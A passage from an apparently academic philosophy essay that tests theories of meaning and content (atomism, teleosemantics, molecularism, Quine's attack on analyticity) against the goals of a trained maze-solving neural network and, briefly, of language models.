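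Ludwig's main objections concern Dretske's account of belief, though he thinks similar ones apply to desire. One is that a belief does not lead to any particular movement. Someone who believes another person has insulted him might hit back, plot revenge or do nothing, depending on his other beliefs and desires. Similarly, a state that tracks the cheese sends the mouse up in one maze and left in another, depending on the walls. Dretske could say that training gave the state a flexible role, with effects that depend on which other states are present. But if that role fixes the state's content, the account now relies on inward relations and is no longer strictly atomist.

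Fodor objects to any account that fixes content during a learning period. Suppose a student learns to recognise dogs and then takes a fox for a dog. If the fox had appeared just before the lessons ended, the student would have made the same judgement, so perhaps the student learned to recognise "dog or fox". Fodor also doubts that learning has a definite end. The maze network's training did end, but the problem with the fox still arises. If someone had moved the cheese just before the last training step, the mouse would still sometimes have gone to the corner.

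### What training selected

Teleological theories explain content by what a state is for. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, defines the proper function of a type of thing as, roughly, what it has been doing that explains why it keeps being reproduced. A thing can have a function it doesn't often perform. The eyeblink reflex frequently fires when nothing threatens the eye, but its function is still to keep foreign matter out.

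Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what would satisfy it. Desires are directive. Even a desire that nobody has had before, such as the desire to climb Mount Everest backwards, gets a function from the systems that produce and use desires. She compares such a desire to a chameleon's colouring, which may be new but still has the function of hiding the animal.

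*Teleosemantics* uses vervet monkeys to illustrate the importance of a representation's user. The monkeys run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first call represents a leopard and the second an eagle, because each response helps a monkey survive when that predator is near.

Training keeps changes to a network's weights that raise the score, much as natural selection keeps traits that help organisms reproduce. On this view, the function of a goal state is to produce whatever outcome led training to keep it. This naturally allows for error, since a mouse that goes to an empty corner has made a mistake, like an eye that blinks when nothing is approaching.

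Shea's account covers this case without an analogy. He holds that a system has the task of producing an outcome if it does so robustly, in a range of circumstances, and if a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised that outcome. The system's states represent the features of the world that explain how its internal processing succeeds at the task. Since internal processing is part of the explanation, Shea is at most partly an atomist.

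Philosophers dispute whether selection can single out one outcome. In the Encyclopedia's example, rabbits evolve neurons that fire at the sight of a dog and make the rabbit freeze. The neurons also fire at things that only look like dogs. Natural selection would have favoured them equally whether we describe them as dog detectors or as dog-look-alike detectors. Millikan and Karen Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits and look-alikes do not, so only the response to dogs explains why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar objects that by this reasoning the neurons should represent something more general, such as a kind of predator.

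In the maze, training favoured finding the cheese over going to the exact corner square, which often had none. But it did not favour "reach the cheese" over "go to the top-right region and take any cheese nearby", since both would have earned the reward. If the cheese had always been on the corner square, every rewarded run would have reached both the cheese and the corner.

One reply open to atomists is to follow Millikan and Neander and say that the reward depended on the cheese and not on the corner, because if the cheese had been elsewhere, the program would have rewarded reaching it there. This settles the content, but if the cheese never left the corner square, it makes the goal depend on a fact that never affected any weight.

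Atomists can instead follow Fodor and look at how the trained network responds when someone separates the cheese from the corner. In the maze network both affect its behavior, so this test may again give a disjunctive content, "cheese or corner". But if different states respond to the cheese and to the corner, each state can have its own content. That fits Mini and colleagues' view that the network has more than one goal.

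An atomist could also accept that the content is no more precise than the training. Then there is no fact about whether a mouse in an empty corner has reached its goal. This may be acceptable for a simple network, but it would be harder to accept for a system whose behaviour left little doubt about its goal.

### The copy test

If a goal's content depends on its history, two physically identical systems could have different goals. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact copy of a man. Many people feel that the copy, known as Swampman, would have thoughts. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists Millikan, David Papineau, Dretske and Neander among those whose theories this intuition threatens, because the theories make content depend on functions, and many people think functions depend on history.

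To apply the same test to networks, suppose a random-number generator happens to produce the maze network's 3.5 million parameters. The odds are one in 2 to the power of 112 million if each parameter takes up 32 bits. The chance network responds to every image exactly as the original does, and its states have the same relations to one another. If inward roles alone fix content, the two networks must have the same goals. On a historical account, the chance network has no goal content, because no reward or selection shaped it.

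Atomists do not all give the same answer. On Fodor's theory, content depends only on which links hold now, and these are the same in both networks, so their states have the same content. A holist or molecularist who lets training history help fix content could distinguish the two. The test therefore separates historical accounts from those that ignore history.

In a more realistic case, two networks start with the same weights and train on the same mazes, with the cheese always on the corner square. One training program gives a reward for touching the cheese and the other gives the same reward for entering the corner square, so the rewards are identical at every step. If the random choices in training are also the same, so are the final weights. Yet an account that bases a network's goal on what its reward depended on implies that one network has the goal of reaching cheese and the other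 the goal of reaching the corner.

If someone moves the cheese and both mice walk to the corner, then on this account the first has failed and the second has succeeded, although nothing inside them differs. Someone who wants to predict what the mice will do next can ignore this difference. A historical theorist may reply that content has another purpose, which is to explain how a system came to be as it is and what counts as a malfunction.

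Ludwig finds this unconvincing as an account of everyday explanation. He argues that if people learned someone had existed for exactly five minutes, they would still explain that person's behaviour by the person's reasons. Shea accepts that a creature made by chance starts without content, but thinks it can gain some as it learns and survives. If a network were made by chance and its weights were fixed, it could not learn, although its users might keep it because it reached the cheese.

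These results do not affect ordinary copies. When a developer copies a file of weights, the new network exists because of what the old one did. Millikan's functions belong to things that are reproduced, so the copy can inherit the original's functions.

### Two representations of one thing

The case of the man who longs to meet a novelist but avoids her as his neighbour is a version of Gottlob Frege's Venus example. "Hesperus" names the evening star and "Phosphorus" the morning star, and both are Venus. Yet, as Fodor and Lepore note, someone can deny that Hesperus is Phosphorus without contradicting herself. According to Yen, critics of atomism conclude that relations to other words must help determine what the names mean.

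If a network was trained with the cheese always on the corner square, one of its states might respond to the cheese's colour and another to its position. Both states would have led the network to the same object throughout training. An atomist can still distinguish them because they respond to different properties and would lead the network to different places if the cheese moved.

This reply fails if two states track the same property by different means. Fodor answers that such states have the same content but are different symbols or, in a network, different vehicles. The man has two representations of the novelist, and only one is connected to his longing. On this view, his behaviour depends on which representation is active as well as on what it represents, so the atomist gives up the idea that content alone explains behaviour. This is a small loss in a network, since researchers can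 inspect the vehicles directly.

Atomism has more trouble with conditional goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theories work best for words like "cat" and badly for words like "unless" and "big". If the maze network's goal is "cheese if near, else corner", a state could respond to the cheese and to the corner, but the maze contains nothing that a state representing "if" or "else" could respond to. The atomist could treat the condition as a switch between two goals, not as part of any goal's content. Alternatively, the atomist could let an inferential role fix the meaning of "if", which gives up atomism for that part of the content.

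### Antony on having a concept

The philosopher Louise Antony offers atomists a way to admit that inference matters. Some properties, such as being a democracy, are theoretical in the sense that only something capable of inference can come to respond selectively to them. People have to work out whether a country is a democracy from what they know about elections, courts and so on, so nobody could have the concept of democracy and no other concepts. But the concept's content can still come from its relation to democracy, whatever connections to other concepts make that relation possible.

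A possible example is the distance from the mouse to the cheese along the path. A simple detector can find a patch of yellow, but path distance depends on the walls, so a state that tracks it must draw on other states that represent the walls. If a researcher cut those connections, the state would stop tracking distance and, on an atomist account that ties content to present relations, would lose its content. On Antony's view, the connections were still only a means of maintaining the outward relation, and so were not constitutive. Another network could calculate the distance by different steps and have a state with the same content, so although the state needs some inward relations, no particular one meets the definition of a constitutive role.

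Atomism is therefore hard to refute by damaging a network. The damage counts against atomism only if it changes the content but not the relation to the world, and showing this requires independent evidence of what the content is.

### Why the atomist still needs roles

Even if the atomist finds a relation to the world that makes a state represent the mouse reaching the cheese, that state could be either a goal or a prediction that the mouse will get there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes why a state has any content from why it has its particular content. Neither answer determines whether the state is a goal.

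Millikan illustrates the difference with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper can use a grocery list as instructions for what to buy or as a record of what she has bought. If the list and the bag do not match, she should change the bag in the first case and the list in the second. The words "eggs" and "milk" have the same relation to eggs and milk in both cases, but the shopper uses the list differently.

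Millikan would object to separating the two questions so sharply, because she holds that there is no content without an attitude and that content is only one aspect of a belief or desire. But on her account, too, a state is directive because of how it is supposed to guide the mechanisms that use it. Those mechanisms are inside the system, so whether a state is a goal still depends partly on its role there.

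Millikan also describes representations that are more primitive than beliefs or desires. With a food call, a hen tells her chicks both that food is here and that they should come and eat it. The call leads straight to action, without a separate belief about food and desire to eat. If the maze network uses its cheese state only to steer towards the cheese, the state may be of this kind. It would both represent where the cheese is and direct the mouse there. A purely directive state, in her view, is useless unless the system can combine it with information about the world. A goal that is distinct from any belief would therefore need connections to other states.

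Most theories of desire also refer to roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a common view is that an organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring that outcome about. This definition mentions beliefs, and it can count people as wanting things they don't want. A nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way, and the definition then implies that she wants to double-fault. Theories based on function avoid this result, since producing double faults is not what such a belief is for, but they still define a desire by what it is supposed to do.

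Timothy Schroeder's theory, which develops Dretske's, still relies on a role, so it does not suit an atomist who wants to avoid roles altogether. Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, and driving learning is a role that representations play inside a learning system. On this view, a creature that could never move or feel might have desires, as long as it could represent things and learn in the right way. But no state plays this role in a network whose weights no longer change.

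None of this refutes atomism about content. Fodor treats wanting as a computational relation to a symbol and explains separately what the symbol means. But an atomist about content must still say which roles make a state a goal, which resembles the question atomism was meant to avoid. A holist could claim that any change in how a state guides action ends the goal, while a molecularist would count only some changes.

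The need for roles also limits how stable goals are under atomism. Suppose an edit removed the cheese state's influence on movement but left its response to cheese intact. On Fodor's theory, the state would still represent cheese, but the mouse would no longer be trying to reach it.

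## Molecularism and the analytic/synthetic objection

A molecularist has to separate the causal roles that fix what a state is a goal of from those that don't. An atomist needs to separate roles only to settle whether the state is a goal at all. In the maze network, a molecularist might say that the cheese-seeking state's constitutive role is to combine with information about the maze to produce steps towards the cheese, and that its slight effect on the no-move action is incidental. Critics object that, for words, drawing any such line between roles means distinguishing analytic from synthetic truths, a distinction that many philosophers think Quine (1951) discredited in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*.

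### Quine on truth by meaning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives "Pediatricians are doctors" as an example of an analytic sentence, one that is true because of what its words mean. "Pediatricians are rich" is synthetic, because its truth also depends on how much money pediatricians have.

Quine divides the sentences that philosophers call analytic into two classes. The first contains logical truths such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however one reinterprets "man" and "married", as long as "no" and "un-" keep their meanings. The second contains sentences such as "No bachelor is married", which would be false if "bachelor" meant "dentist" but becomes a logical truth when "unmarried man" replaces its synonym "bachelor". Quine's main complaint is about the second class, whose sentences count as analytic only because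 of synonymy. He thinks synonymy is no clearer than analyticity.

Quine argues that appealing to definition doesn't explain why "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonymous. The writer of a dictionary reports how people already use words, so the entry records an existing synonymy. Philosophers who sharpen a vague term still have to preserve what it meant in the contexts where it was clear. A definition makes two expressions synonymous only when someone introduces a new symbol as an abbreviation, and most ordinary words did not begin like that.

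Another suggestion is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. Replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" in "'Bachelor' has less than ten letters" does make it false, though Quine is willing to set quotations aside. The test may still be too weak. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may be true of exactly the same animals, so swapping them in a plain description of an animal would never make a true description false, even though they differ in meaning. Synonymy would be easy to define using analyticity, since two terms are synonyms if the sentence that equates them is analytic, but then each notion would depend on the other.

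These arguments challenge anyone who relies on the notion of synonymy or analyticity to explain that notion without circularity, but they do not show that "bachelor" and "unmarried man" differ in meaning.

### Fodor and Lepore's dilemma

Fodor and Lepore use Quine's conclusion against every theory that explains meaning by inferential role. Their argument has the following steps:

1. If inferential role constitutes meaning, a word's meaning is either its whole inferential role or some part of it.
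2. Meaning is compositional: the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its words and the way they are put together.
3. Whole inferential roles are not compositional.
4. The only part of an inferential role that is compositional is the part made up of analytic inferences.
5. There is no principled distinction between analytic inferences and the rest.
6. So inferential role does not constitute meaning.

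Step 3 is a problem for holists, and steps 4 and 5 are problems for molecularists. Fodor and Lepore refuse to give up step 2 because compositionality explains how people understand sentences they have never heard or read before. It also explains why any language that can express the thought that John loves Mary can express the thought that Mary loves John.

Their case for step 3 again rests on the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous". They argue that it does not help to define roles by probabilities, as Hartry Field does. On his theory, a thought's role consists of the probabilities that someone would give it on the assumption of each other thought. Suppose someone believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, and that ten items are both. She thinks that nine of the ten brown cows are dangerous and that nothing else is. For her, the chance of being dangerous is 0.9% for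 a cow, 0.9% for a brown thing and 90% for a brown cow. Someone else might accept the same totals but believe that nine white cows and nine brown bears are dangerous and that all ten brown cows are harmless. His first two figures would be the same as hers, but his third would be zero. The figures for "cow" and "brown" therefore do not determine the figure for "brown cow".

Step 4 relies on the definition of a compositional inference as one that the roles of its words guarantee. The theory being criticized identifies those roles with the words' meanings, so a compositional inference is valid by virtue of meaning and therefore analytic. A molecularist would like to use this to keep the inference from "brown cow" to "animal" and drop the one from "brown cow" to "dangerous".

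Fodor and Lepore consider whether compositionality could distinguish analytic from synthetic inferences. It guarantees the inference from "brown cow" to "brown", since the conclusion is part of the phrase. But neither "animal" nor "dangerous" is part of the phrase, so compositionality doesn't separate the inference to one from the inference to the other. That would require a definition of "cow" that mentions animals, and Quine's arguments leave no principled notion of definition. Fodor and Lepore also doubt that analyticity could come in degrees, because compositionality would then come in degrees too, and people would only "sort of" understand new sentences.

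Fodor and Lepore also make a charge of circularity. Analytic inferences are guaranteed by meaning, so a theory that uses them to explain meaning assumes what it is supposed to explain. The dilemma also threatens the usual argument for holism, which relies on the lack of a principled line between roles that count and roles that don't. If Fodor and Lepore are right, no roles count without such a line, and only atomism is left.

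### Block's defence of inferential roles

Block (1993), in *Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality*, argues that whole inferential roles can be compositional. In his version of the example, someone infers "dangerous" from "rattling snake". Block asks why the role of "snake" should not include the inference to "dangerous if rattling". If it does, the role of the phrase comes from the roles of its words.

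He makes this exact by starting with sentences, since people infer from one sentence to another. For a sentence S and a word w,

value(S) = (inferences to S, inferences from S),

value(w) = the set of value(S) for every sentence S that contains w.

The value of "Water floats ships" is then already a member of the value of "water", and one could find it there by searching. Likewise, in the cow example, the role of "This cow is dangerous" includes its probability given every other sentence, including its 90% probability given "This is brown". The role of "cow" therefore already contained the information that seemed to be missing.

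This construction satisfies the definition of compositionality but makes compositionality much less useful. To know what "water" means, a speaker would have to know the role of every sentence that contains it, so her grasp of the word could not explain how she understands a new sentence containing it. Block accepts this. He distinguishes between a function that maps the values of parts to the values of wholes and an account of how people represent and combine meanings. Only such an account can explain why someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and Block holds that a purely semantic theory need not provide one. Fodor and Lepore insisted on compositionality because it explains such abilities, so Block's reply succeeds only if a theory of meaning can leave that explanation to psychology. McCullagh, in *Do inferential roles compose?*, argues instead that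 a theory of inferential role can meet even Fodor and Lepore's stronger requirement.

Block's construction mainly helps holists, but he also gives molecularists a reason not to rely on analytic truths. There are too few of them to distinguish some meanings. For example, it is analytic that cats are animals and grown-up kittens, and that dogs are animals and grown-up puppies. The pattern is the same apart from the words themselves, so analytic inferences alone could not give "cat" and "dog" different meanings. A fact such as dogs' barking would separate them, but "Dogs bark" is not analytic.

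Block argues that the inferences that fix meaning need not be analytic if what they fix is narrow content. Narrow content depends only on what is inside the thinker, so exact duplicates share it even if their surroundings differ. Wide content also depends on the surroundings. Block imagines a planet where a man just like the physicist Richard Feynman is only a front for a shy genius who feeds him his lines. Block and his duplicate there both say "Feynman was a genius", with the same narrow content, but only Block is right. The narrow content alone is therefore neither true nor false, so it cannot be analytic, or true by virtue of meaning.

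A critic could reply that some narrow contents might produce a truth in every environment, and that this would be close enough to analyticity. Block calls this property hyper-analyticity and argues that ordinary constitutive inferences lack it. In an example he takes from Stephen White, people on another planet use "water" for H₂O, but most of the things they call "liquid" are slippery granular solids. "Water is a liquid" is true when we say it and false when they do, although its narrow content is the same. So the inference from "water" to "liquid" can help constitute the narrow content of "water" and still lead from a truth to a falsehood.

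Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, thinks that the reply misses Quine's point. If someone stipulates that a kind of meaning does not involve truth, then trivially nothing is true by virtue of it. But Quine would have been equally unhappy with sentences that people could assert by virtue of meaning alone. Block answers that asserting something commits one to its truth, so narrow contents cannot be asserted either. This may show that a holist about narrow content can do without analytic truths, but it does not help a molecularist decide which inferences fix narrow content. Block admits that nobody has worked out a theory of inferential role in detail.

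### Why constitutive does not mean analytic

Boghossian also has objections that do not depend on narrow content. He begins with Fodor and Lepore's explanation of step 5, which is that no inference is valid by virtue of meaning alone. In *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, Boghossian (1994) distinguishes two things this might mean. A purely analytic sentence would be true because of its meaning alone, without logic, while an impurely analytic sentence is true because of its meaning together with logic, as "No bachelor is married" seems to be. He sees no reason for a theory of inferential role to require pure analyticity, so the dispute is about the impure kind.

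Boghossian argues that anyone who believes in definite meanings has to accept impure analyticity. If there are facts about what expressions mean, there are facts about whether two of them mean the same. Suppose "vixen" and "female fox" do. Then replacing "vixen" with "female fox" turns the inference from "x is a vixen" to "x is a female fox" into an inference from "x is a female fox" to itself, which is logically valid. If no inference were analytic, no expressions would be synonymous, and he finds it hard to see how sameness of meaning could be a definite property if no two expressions had it. The claim that no inferences are analytic would therefore count against every theory of meaning, including the atomism that Fodor and Lepore prefer.

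As Boghossian points out, Fodor and Lepore make a similar argument themselves. On a theory like the psychologist B. F. Skinner's, "dog" means dog because speakers have a habit of saying it when dogs are around. If exactly the same stimuli prompted a speaker to say "dog" and "shmog", then "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be analytic in her language. They think it would be absurd to reject Skinner's theory for that reason alone.

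Their book also contains a weaker reading of Quine, on which he showed only that people do not know analytic truths a priori, or independently of experience. Boghossian replies that this reading leaves a gap in the dilemma, because a molecularist could look for another way to pick out the constitutive inferences. Causal theories of meaning produce many analytic truths that nobody knows a priori. For example, the speaker with two words for dogs might have to study her own habits to discover that the words are synonyms.

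Boghossian considers his most interesting objection to be the one against an assumption he calls "The Principle". It states that if someone's disposition to make an inference is constitutive of what a sentence means for her, the inference is analytic in her language. Many philosophers have taken this for granted, and there is a tempting argument for it:

1. Accepting "All dogs are animals" is constitutive of "dog" meaning dog.
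2. So "dog" means dog for a speaker only if she holds that sentence true.
3. So if "dog" means dog for her, she holds the sentence true.
4. So if "dog" means dog for her, the sentence is true, and it is analytic.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because holding a sentence true does not make it true. Even if the sentence is true, facts about dogs might make it true. Likewise, a speaker might have to treat the inference from "rattling" to "dangerous" as valid to mean what she does by those words, but it would not follow that the inference is valid, let alone that meaning makes it valid. Boghossian admits that he used the bad argument in an earlier draft.

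Suppose, for example, that in some community nobody counts as meaning atom by "atom" unless they accept the sentence "Atoms cannot be divided." Accepting the sentence would then be constitutive of the word's meaning there, but the sentence would be false, because atoms can be divided.

Boghossian finds in Quine's remarks on logic another possible reason for a theory to treat an inference as constitutive even if it is not analytic. Quine thought that someone who appeared to reject our logical principles would probably mean something unusual by "and" or "all", yet he denied that those principles are true by virtue of meaning. Many readers found these two views inconsistent, but they are consistent if the Principle is false. Quine's reason for suspecting a difference in meaning was that the principles are obvious, and a translation on which people deny what is obvious is probably a bad one.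 An empirical truth could be obvious enough for the same reasoning to apply.

If Boghossian is right, an inference can be constitutive without being analytic, so the molecularist does not need a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. It would not matter if there were very few analytic truths, as Hilary Putnam thought. Fodor and Lepore would also lose their only reason to expect that counting some roles leads to counting all of them, which was that nobody can separate the analytic from the synthetic.

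In their reply to Boghossian, Fodor and Lepore gave a third account of what Quine had shown, which was that there are no inferences whose acceptance is constitutive of what people mean. Boghossian points out that this makes their argument very short. A theory of inferential role is by definition the view that some inferences are constitutive, Quine showed that none are, and so the theory is false. The argument no longer needs compositionality. Since the new premise is just the denial of the theory, Boghossian concludes that the argument begs the question.

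The charge is fair against an argument that assumes this conclusion, but a critic could try to support the conclusion. Quine asked for an explanation of synonymy that did not rely on analyticity. Similarly, the critic can ask a molecularist to explain "constitutive" without relying on sameness of content. If she failed, that would not prove that no inferences are constitutive. But the difference between accepting a sentence and the sentence being true does not help her answer the request.

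### What the molecularist still owes

Boghossian is prepared to infer from "x is a dentist" that x makes a living by tending to other people's teeth, and that x is probably rich. He is not prepared to infer that x snores loudly at night, so that inference is not part of the word's role for him. A molecularist has to find a property that makes the inference about teeth constitutive of the word's meaning and that the inference about wealth lacks. Boghossian agrees that nobody has solved this problem. He allows that it may have no solution, since for all he knows two expressions could have the same inferential role and differ in meaning. He regards a theory that simply selects the analytic inferences as circular, because it would explain a word's meaning by inferences that are valid by virtue of that meaning.

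Yen accepts that the lack of an agreed criterion does not show that there is no line. Her complaint is that without one, molecularists give no reason to prefer their view to holism. They often appeal to pairs of examples, such as Michael Devitt's "bachelor". Breaking its link to "frustrated" seems to leave the meaning of "bachelor" alone, while breaking its link to "unmarried" does not. Yen argues that a counterexample to holism would have to satisfy two conditions:

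- the meaning of "bachelor" stays the same when its link to "frustrated" changes;
- none of its other links changes at the same time.

Without the second condition, a change elsewhere might have compensated for the broken link. This condition is hard to meet because beliefs are interdependent. Someone who stops thinking of bachelors as frustrated may also change her mind about whether they are lonely or want to marry. Even a case that met both conditions would not trouble a holist who, like Jackman, thinks content can survive small changes in what determines it.

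In *Semantic Holism Revisited*, Yen (2016) concludes that molecularists need a difference in kind between the relations that fix meaning and the rest. She grants that Devitt's criterion, which counts only the relations that help to determine what a word refers to, is principled, but she denies that it gives any reason to favour molecularism. Yen defends holism, and a molecularist might suspect that her standard is too high, since a difference of degree can also be real.

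But if constitutive and incidental roles differed only in degree, molecularism would be close to graded holism. A molecularist who says that a state can lose any number of incidental roles and keep its content needs to explain why even the smallest constitutive role counts for more than all the incidental ones together, which is hard to do unless the two differ in kind.

### Networks with and without sentences

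These philosophers wrote about words and thoughts, and none of them applies the objection to a trained network's goals. The following extension of their arguments gives different results for a network that only acts and for one that writes.

The maze network has no sentences to accept, and the link from its cheese-seeking state to a step to the left is neither valid nor invalid. Validity might apply to the network's map, if it has one. If states that represent the walls and the cheese jointly cause a state that represents the length of the path, one can ask whether accurate inputs guarantee an accurate result. A goal, however, is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Whether the steps it leads to would achieve it nearly always depends on where the walls are, rather than on the content of the goal alone. Validity by virtue of meaning therefore does not clearly apply to the roles of this goal, so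 a molecularist about the maze network can accept everything Quine wrote about analytic sentences.

The compositionality objection to holism is also weaker here. Fodor and Lepore defend compositionality by pointing to what speakers of a language can do, but the mouse heads for the cheese or the corner, which gives little reason to think that the network builds new goals by recombining parts of old ones.

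A molecularist still needs a principled way to decide which roles are constitutive. She cannot pick them out as the roles that make the state a goal of reaching cheese, since that is what she is trying to explain. A few very general roles are not enough either. If she counts only the fact that the state combines with a map and causes steps towards a place on it, a goal of reaching the corner could have exactly the same role, much as "cat" and "dog" share their pattern of analytic truths. To tell the two goals apart, she has to include more specific inward relations, such as the influence of the distance to the cheese, or add an outward relation to cheese itself. Either choice needs a reason that doesn't already assume which goal the network has.

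A language model can produce sentences that philosophers argue about. It can write that vixens are female foxes and answer "no" when asked whether a bachelor can be married. Rapaport's *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* defends a holist theory for computational systems that understand language, on which an expression's meaning is its role in the complete system of expressions. It makes sense to ask of such a system which inferences are analytic and whether compositionality is a problem. But a model can write a sentence without accepting it, for instance when it tells a story in which cats are reptiles. To apply Boghossian's distinction, we must first say what it is for a model to hold a sentence true.

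The meaning of a model's sentences is also separate from the content of its goals. One example is a state for the programming step "check for palindromes", of the kind that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied. After an edit, the model might deny that palindromes read the same in both directions, while the state still led it to write correct palindrome checkers in Python and C++. A molecularist could treat the state's link to the code as constitutive and its link to the sentence as incidental, so the goal would survive the edit. The sentence is analytic, but that does not count against this choice. The speaker who has not noticed that "dog" and "shmog" are synonyms also fails to accept an analytic truth, yet she still means dog by both words.

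## Criteria for constitutive roles that do not use analyticity

Fodor and Lepore doubted that anything other than analyticity could distinguish the constitutive inferences from the rest. Devitt's *A Case for Semantic Localism* (1995) quotes their mocking suggestion that an inference might be constitutive because of its length, or because it takes place on a Tuesday. Philosophers have offered more serious criteria, and the seven considered here do not rely on truth by virtue of meaning. They were meant for words and concepts, so applying them to the maze network extends the philosophers' work.

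### Three roles to sort

Mini and colleagues looked for the network's response to cheese about halfway through its layers, where it has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly matches the layout of the maze. They inspected the channels and found eleven with high activations at the position of the cheese. I will call the activity in these eleven channels the cheese signal.

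To test whether these channels matter because they carry the cheese's position, Mini and colleagues replaced the channels' activations with values recorded in a different maze. The most likely move at the decision square changed in 11% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in the same place, and in 40% when its cheese was somewhere else. The contrast was smaller when averaged over all the open squares of a maze, with move probabilities shifting by 0.88% when the cheese positions matched and by 1.26% when the other maze's cheese was in a random place. They call these average results somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position.

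Three roles of the cheese signal are useful for comparing the criteria:

- pull: the signal raises the probability of moves towards the cheese;
- fading: the signal affects the mouse's moves less when the cheese is further away;
- wall avoidance: the signal combines with information about the walls, so that the mouse keeps to open squares.

Nobody has measured wall avoidance in this network. In the replacement test, swapping in activations from a maze with different walls seldom changed the mouse's move, which suggests that information about walls mostly travels outside the eleven channels.

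A molecularist who thinks the network's goal is just to reach the cheese would want pull to be constitutive, and fading and wall avoidance to be incidental. If the goal is "cheese if near, else corner", fading is constitutive too.

### A change of meaning or a change of belief

Boghossian discusses Quine's view that people who seem to reject obvious logical principles probably mean something different by their words. That view suggests that, in general, a role is constitutive if a change of meaning would explain its loss better than a change of belief would.

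An observer of an altered network would ask whether a new goal, or the old goal with a changed map, more simply explains its behavior. If the cheese signal stopped drawing the mouse anywhere, a new goal would be the simpler explanation. If the signal stopped fading and the mouse began to cross the whole maze for cheese, most people would say that it still wanted the cheese and had become better at noticing it. If the mouse started pushing against walls, they would suspect a faulty map. So the signal's pull on the mouse is constitutive of the goal, while fading and wall avoidance are incidental.

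But some beliefs are almost impossible to give up even though they aren't part of any word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples "There have been black dogs" and "The earth has existed for more than five minutes". Quine noticed such cases himself. By contrast, "A beard is facial hair" seems to give the meaning of "beard", but people could easily revise it if they cared to.

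People can often tell whether a change in how a word is used changes its meaning. A doctor who proposes a better test for polio does not seem to change the meaning of "polio", but someone who proposes to call unmarried women bachelors does seem to change the meaning of "bachelor". However, the molecularist has to explain why these cases differ, and a criterion that mentions a change of meaning assumes the difference. She could say that the right interpretation is the one that makes the best sense of the whole system, but then every role affects content to some extent, which is close to Jackman's holism.

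### Fixing reference

In *A Critique of the Case for Semantic Holism* (1995), Devitt agrees with Fodor that holism is unacceptable, but denies that if some inferential properties constitute meaning, all of them do. On his criterion, as Yen describes it, an inward relation is constitutive only if it helps to determine what an expression refers to. Devitt defends this criterion by arguing that people ascribe meanings to explain behaviour and to use one another's thoughts and words as guides to reality. When an engineer says that the tank is full of water, her listener learns something about the tank only if he knows what "tank" and "water" refer to.

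In a network, a relation would be constitutive if it helped determine what a state refers to. Which relations are constitutive in the maze network therefore depends on the theory of reference. On a theory like Fodor's, the signal refers to cheese because of how cheese activates it. The connections that carry information from the image to the eleven channels are then constitutive. Pull, fading and wall avoidance are incidental, because they come after the signal and don't affect what activates it. On a theory like Millikan's, reference also depends on what the rest of the network does with the signal. Pull would then be constitutive, since the signal's function is to steer the mouse to cheese. On either theory, Devitt's molecularist has the same difficulty as the atomist in telling a cheese goal from a corner goal.

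Representations that refer to nothing provide the best counterexamples. Rey (2014) argues in *Analytic, A Priori, False-And Maybe Non-Conceptual* that external reference cannot account for concepts such as ghost, or for concepts such as funny, which depend on how people respond to things. Goals can have the same problem because people sometimes attempt the impossible. An inventor who wants to build a perpetual-motion machine and a mathematician who wants to find the largest prime number have different goals, although neither thing exists. Devitt could reply that the goals differ in their parts, since "machine", "motion" and "prime" do refer, but that reply would not help with an empty representation that has no parts.

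Yen accepts that Devitt's criterion is principled, but argues that Devitt gives no reason to prefer molecularism to holism. One of Devitt's arguments assumes that meanings consist entirely of properties that determine reference. As Devitt admits, the argument takes a disputed theory for granted, so it is unlikely to persuade a holist.

Another argument, from Devitt, appeals to everyday explanations. Someone fills a glass from the tap and drinks, and we explain this by saying that she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water quenches thirst. The explanation succeeds even though she and we do not draw all the same inferences from "water". Devitt concludes that the explanation attributes a meaning that depends on only a few shared inferences. Yen repeats Joseph Levine's objection that even if the explanation attributes a non-holistic property, other facts may help it succeed. Similarly,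 we can explain why a match lit by saying that it was struck, but the match also had to be dry and surrounded by oxygen. Devitt concedes that his argument doesn't rule out holistic meanings, but he thinks it stands until someone offers a better account of why such explanations work.

He also argues that we want explanations that cover many people, and that people are unlikely to share a meaning that depends on a great many relations. Yen replies that different relations can produce the same holistic meaning, as with the course grade.

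Yen's reply protects the view that content depends on every inward relation, but not strict holism. Two maze networks trained with different cheese regions differ in countless inward relations. On Devitt's view, their goals have the same content if the relations that fix reference are the same in both. A holist who says they could share a goal must also explain how all those relations combine to produce one content. This gives some reason to prefer Devitt's molecularism, although it does not show that holism is false.

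### Transitions that need no further reason

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke holds that having certain logical concepts requires finding certain inferences "primitively compelling", which means finding them compelling without inferring their correctness from anything else. For example, someone who understands "and" will move from "It is cold and wet" to "It is wet" without looking for a reason. On this criterion, a role is constitutive of a concept if a thinker must find the corresponding inference primitively compelling to have the concept.

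The maze network does not find anything compelling, so the closest equivalent is a transition that leads directly from one state to another, without a state in between that represents a reason for it. Pull may meet this standard. But if fading just results from how the weights pass the signal along, fading meets it too, and so does any other quirk of the weights. Wall avoidance is harder to classify because it uses information about the walls, which may count as a reason. Peacocke's distinction suits thinkers who can support one claim with another, since almost every transition is primitive in a network that cannot do this.

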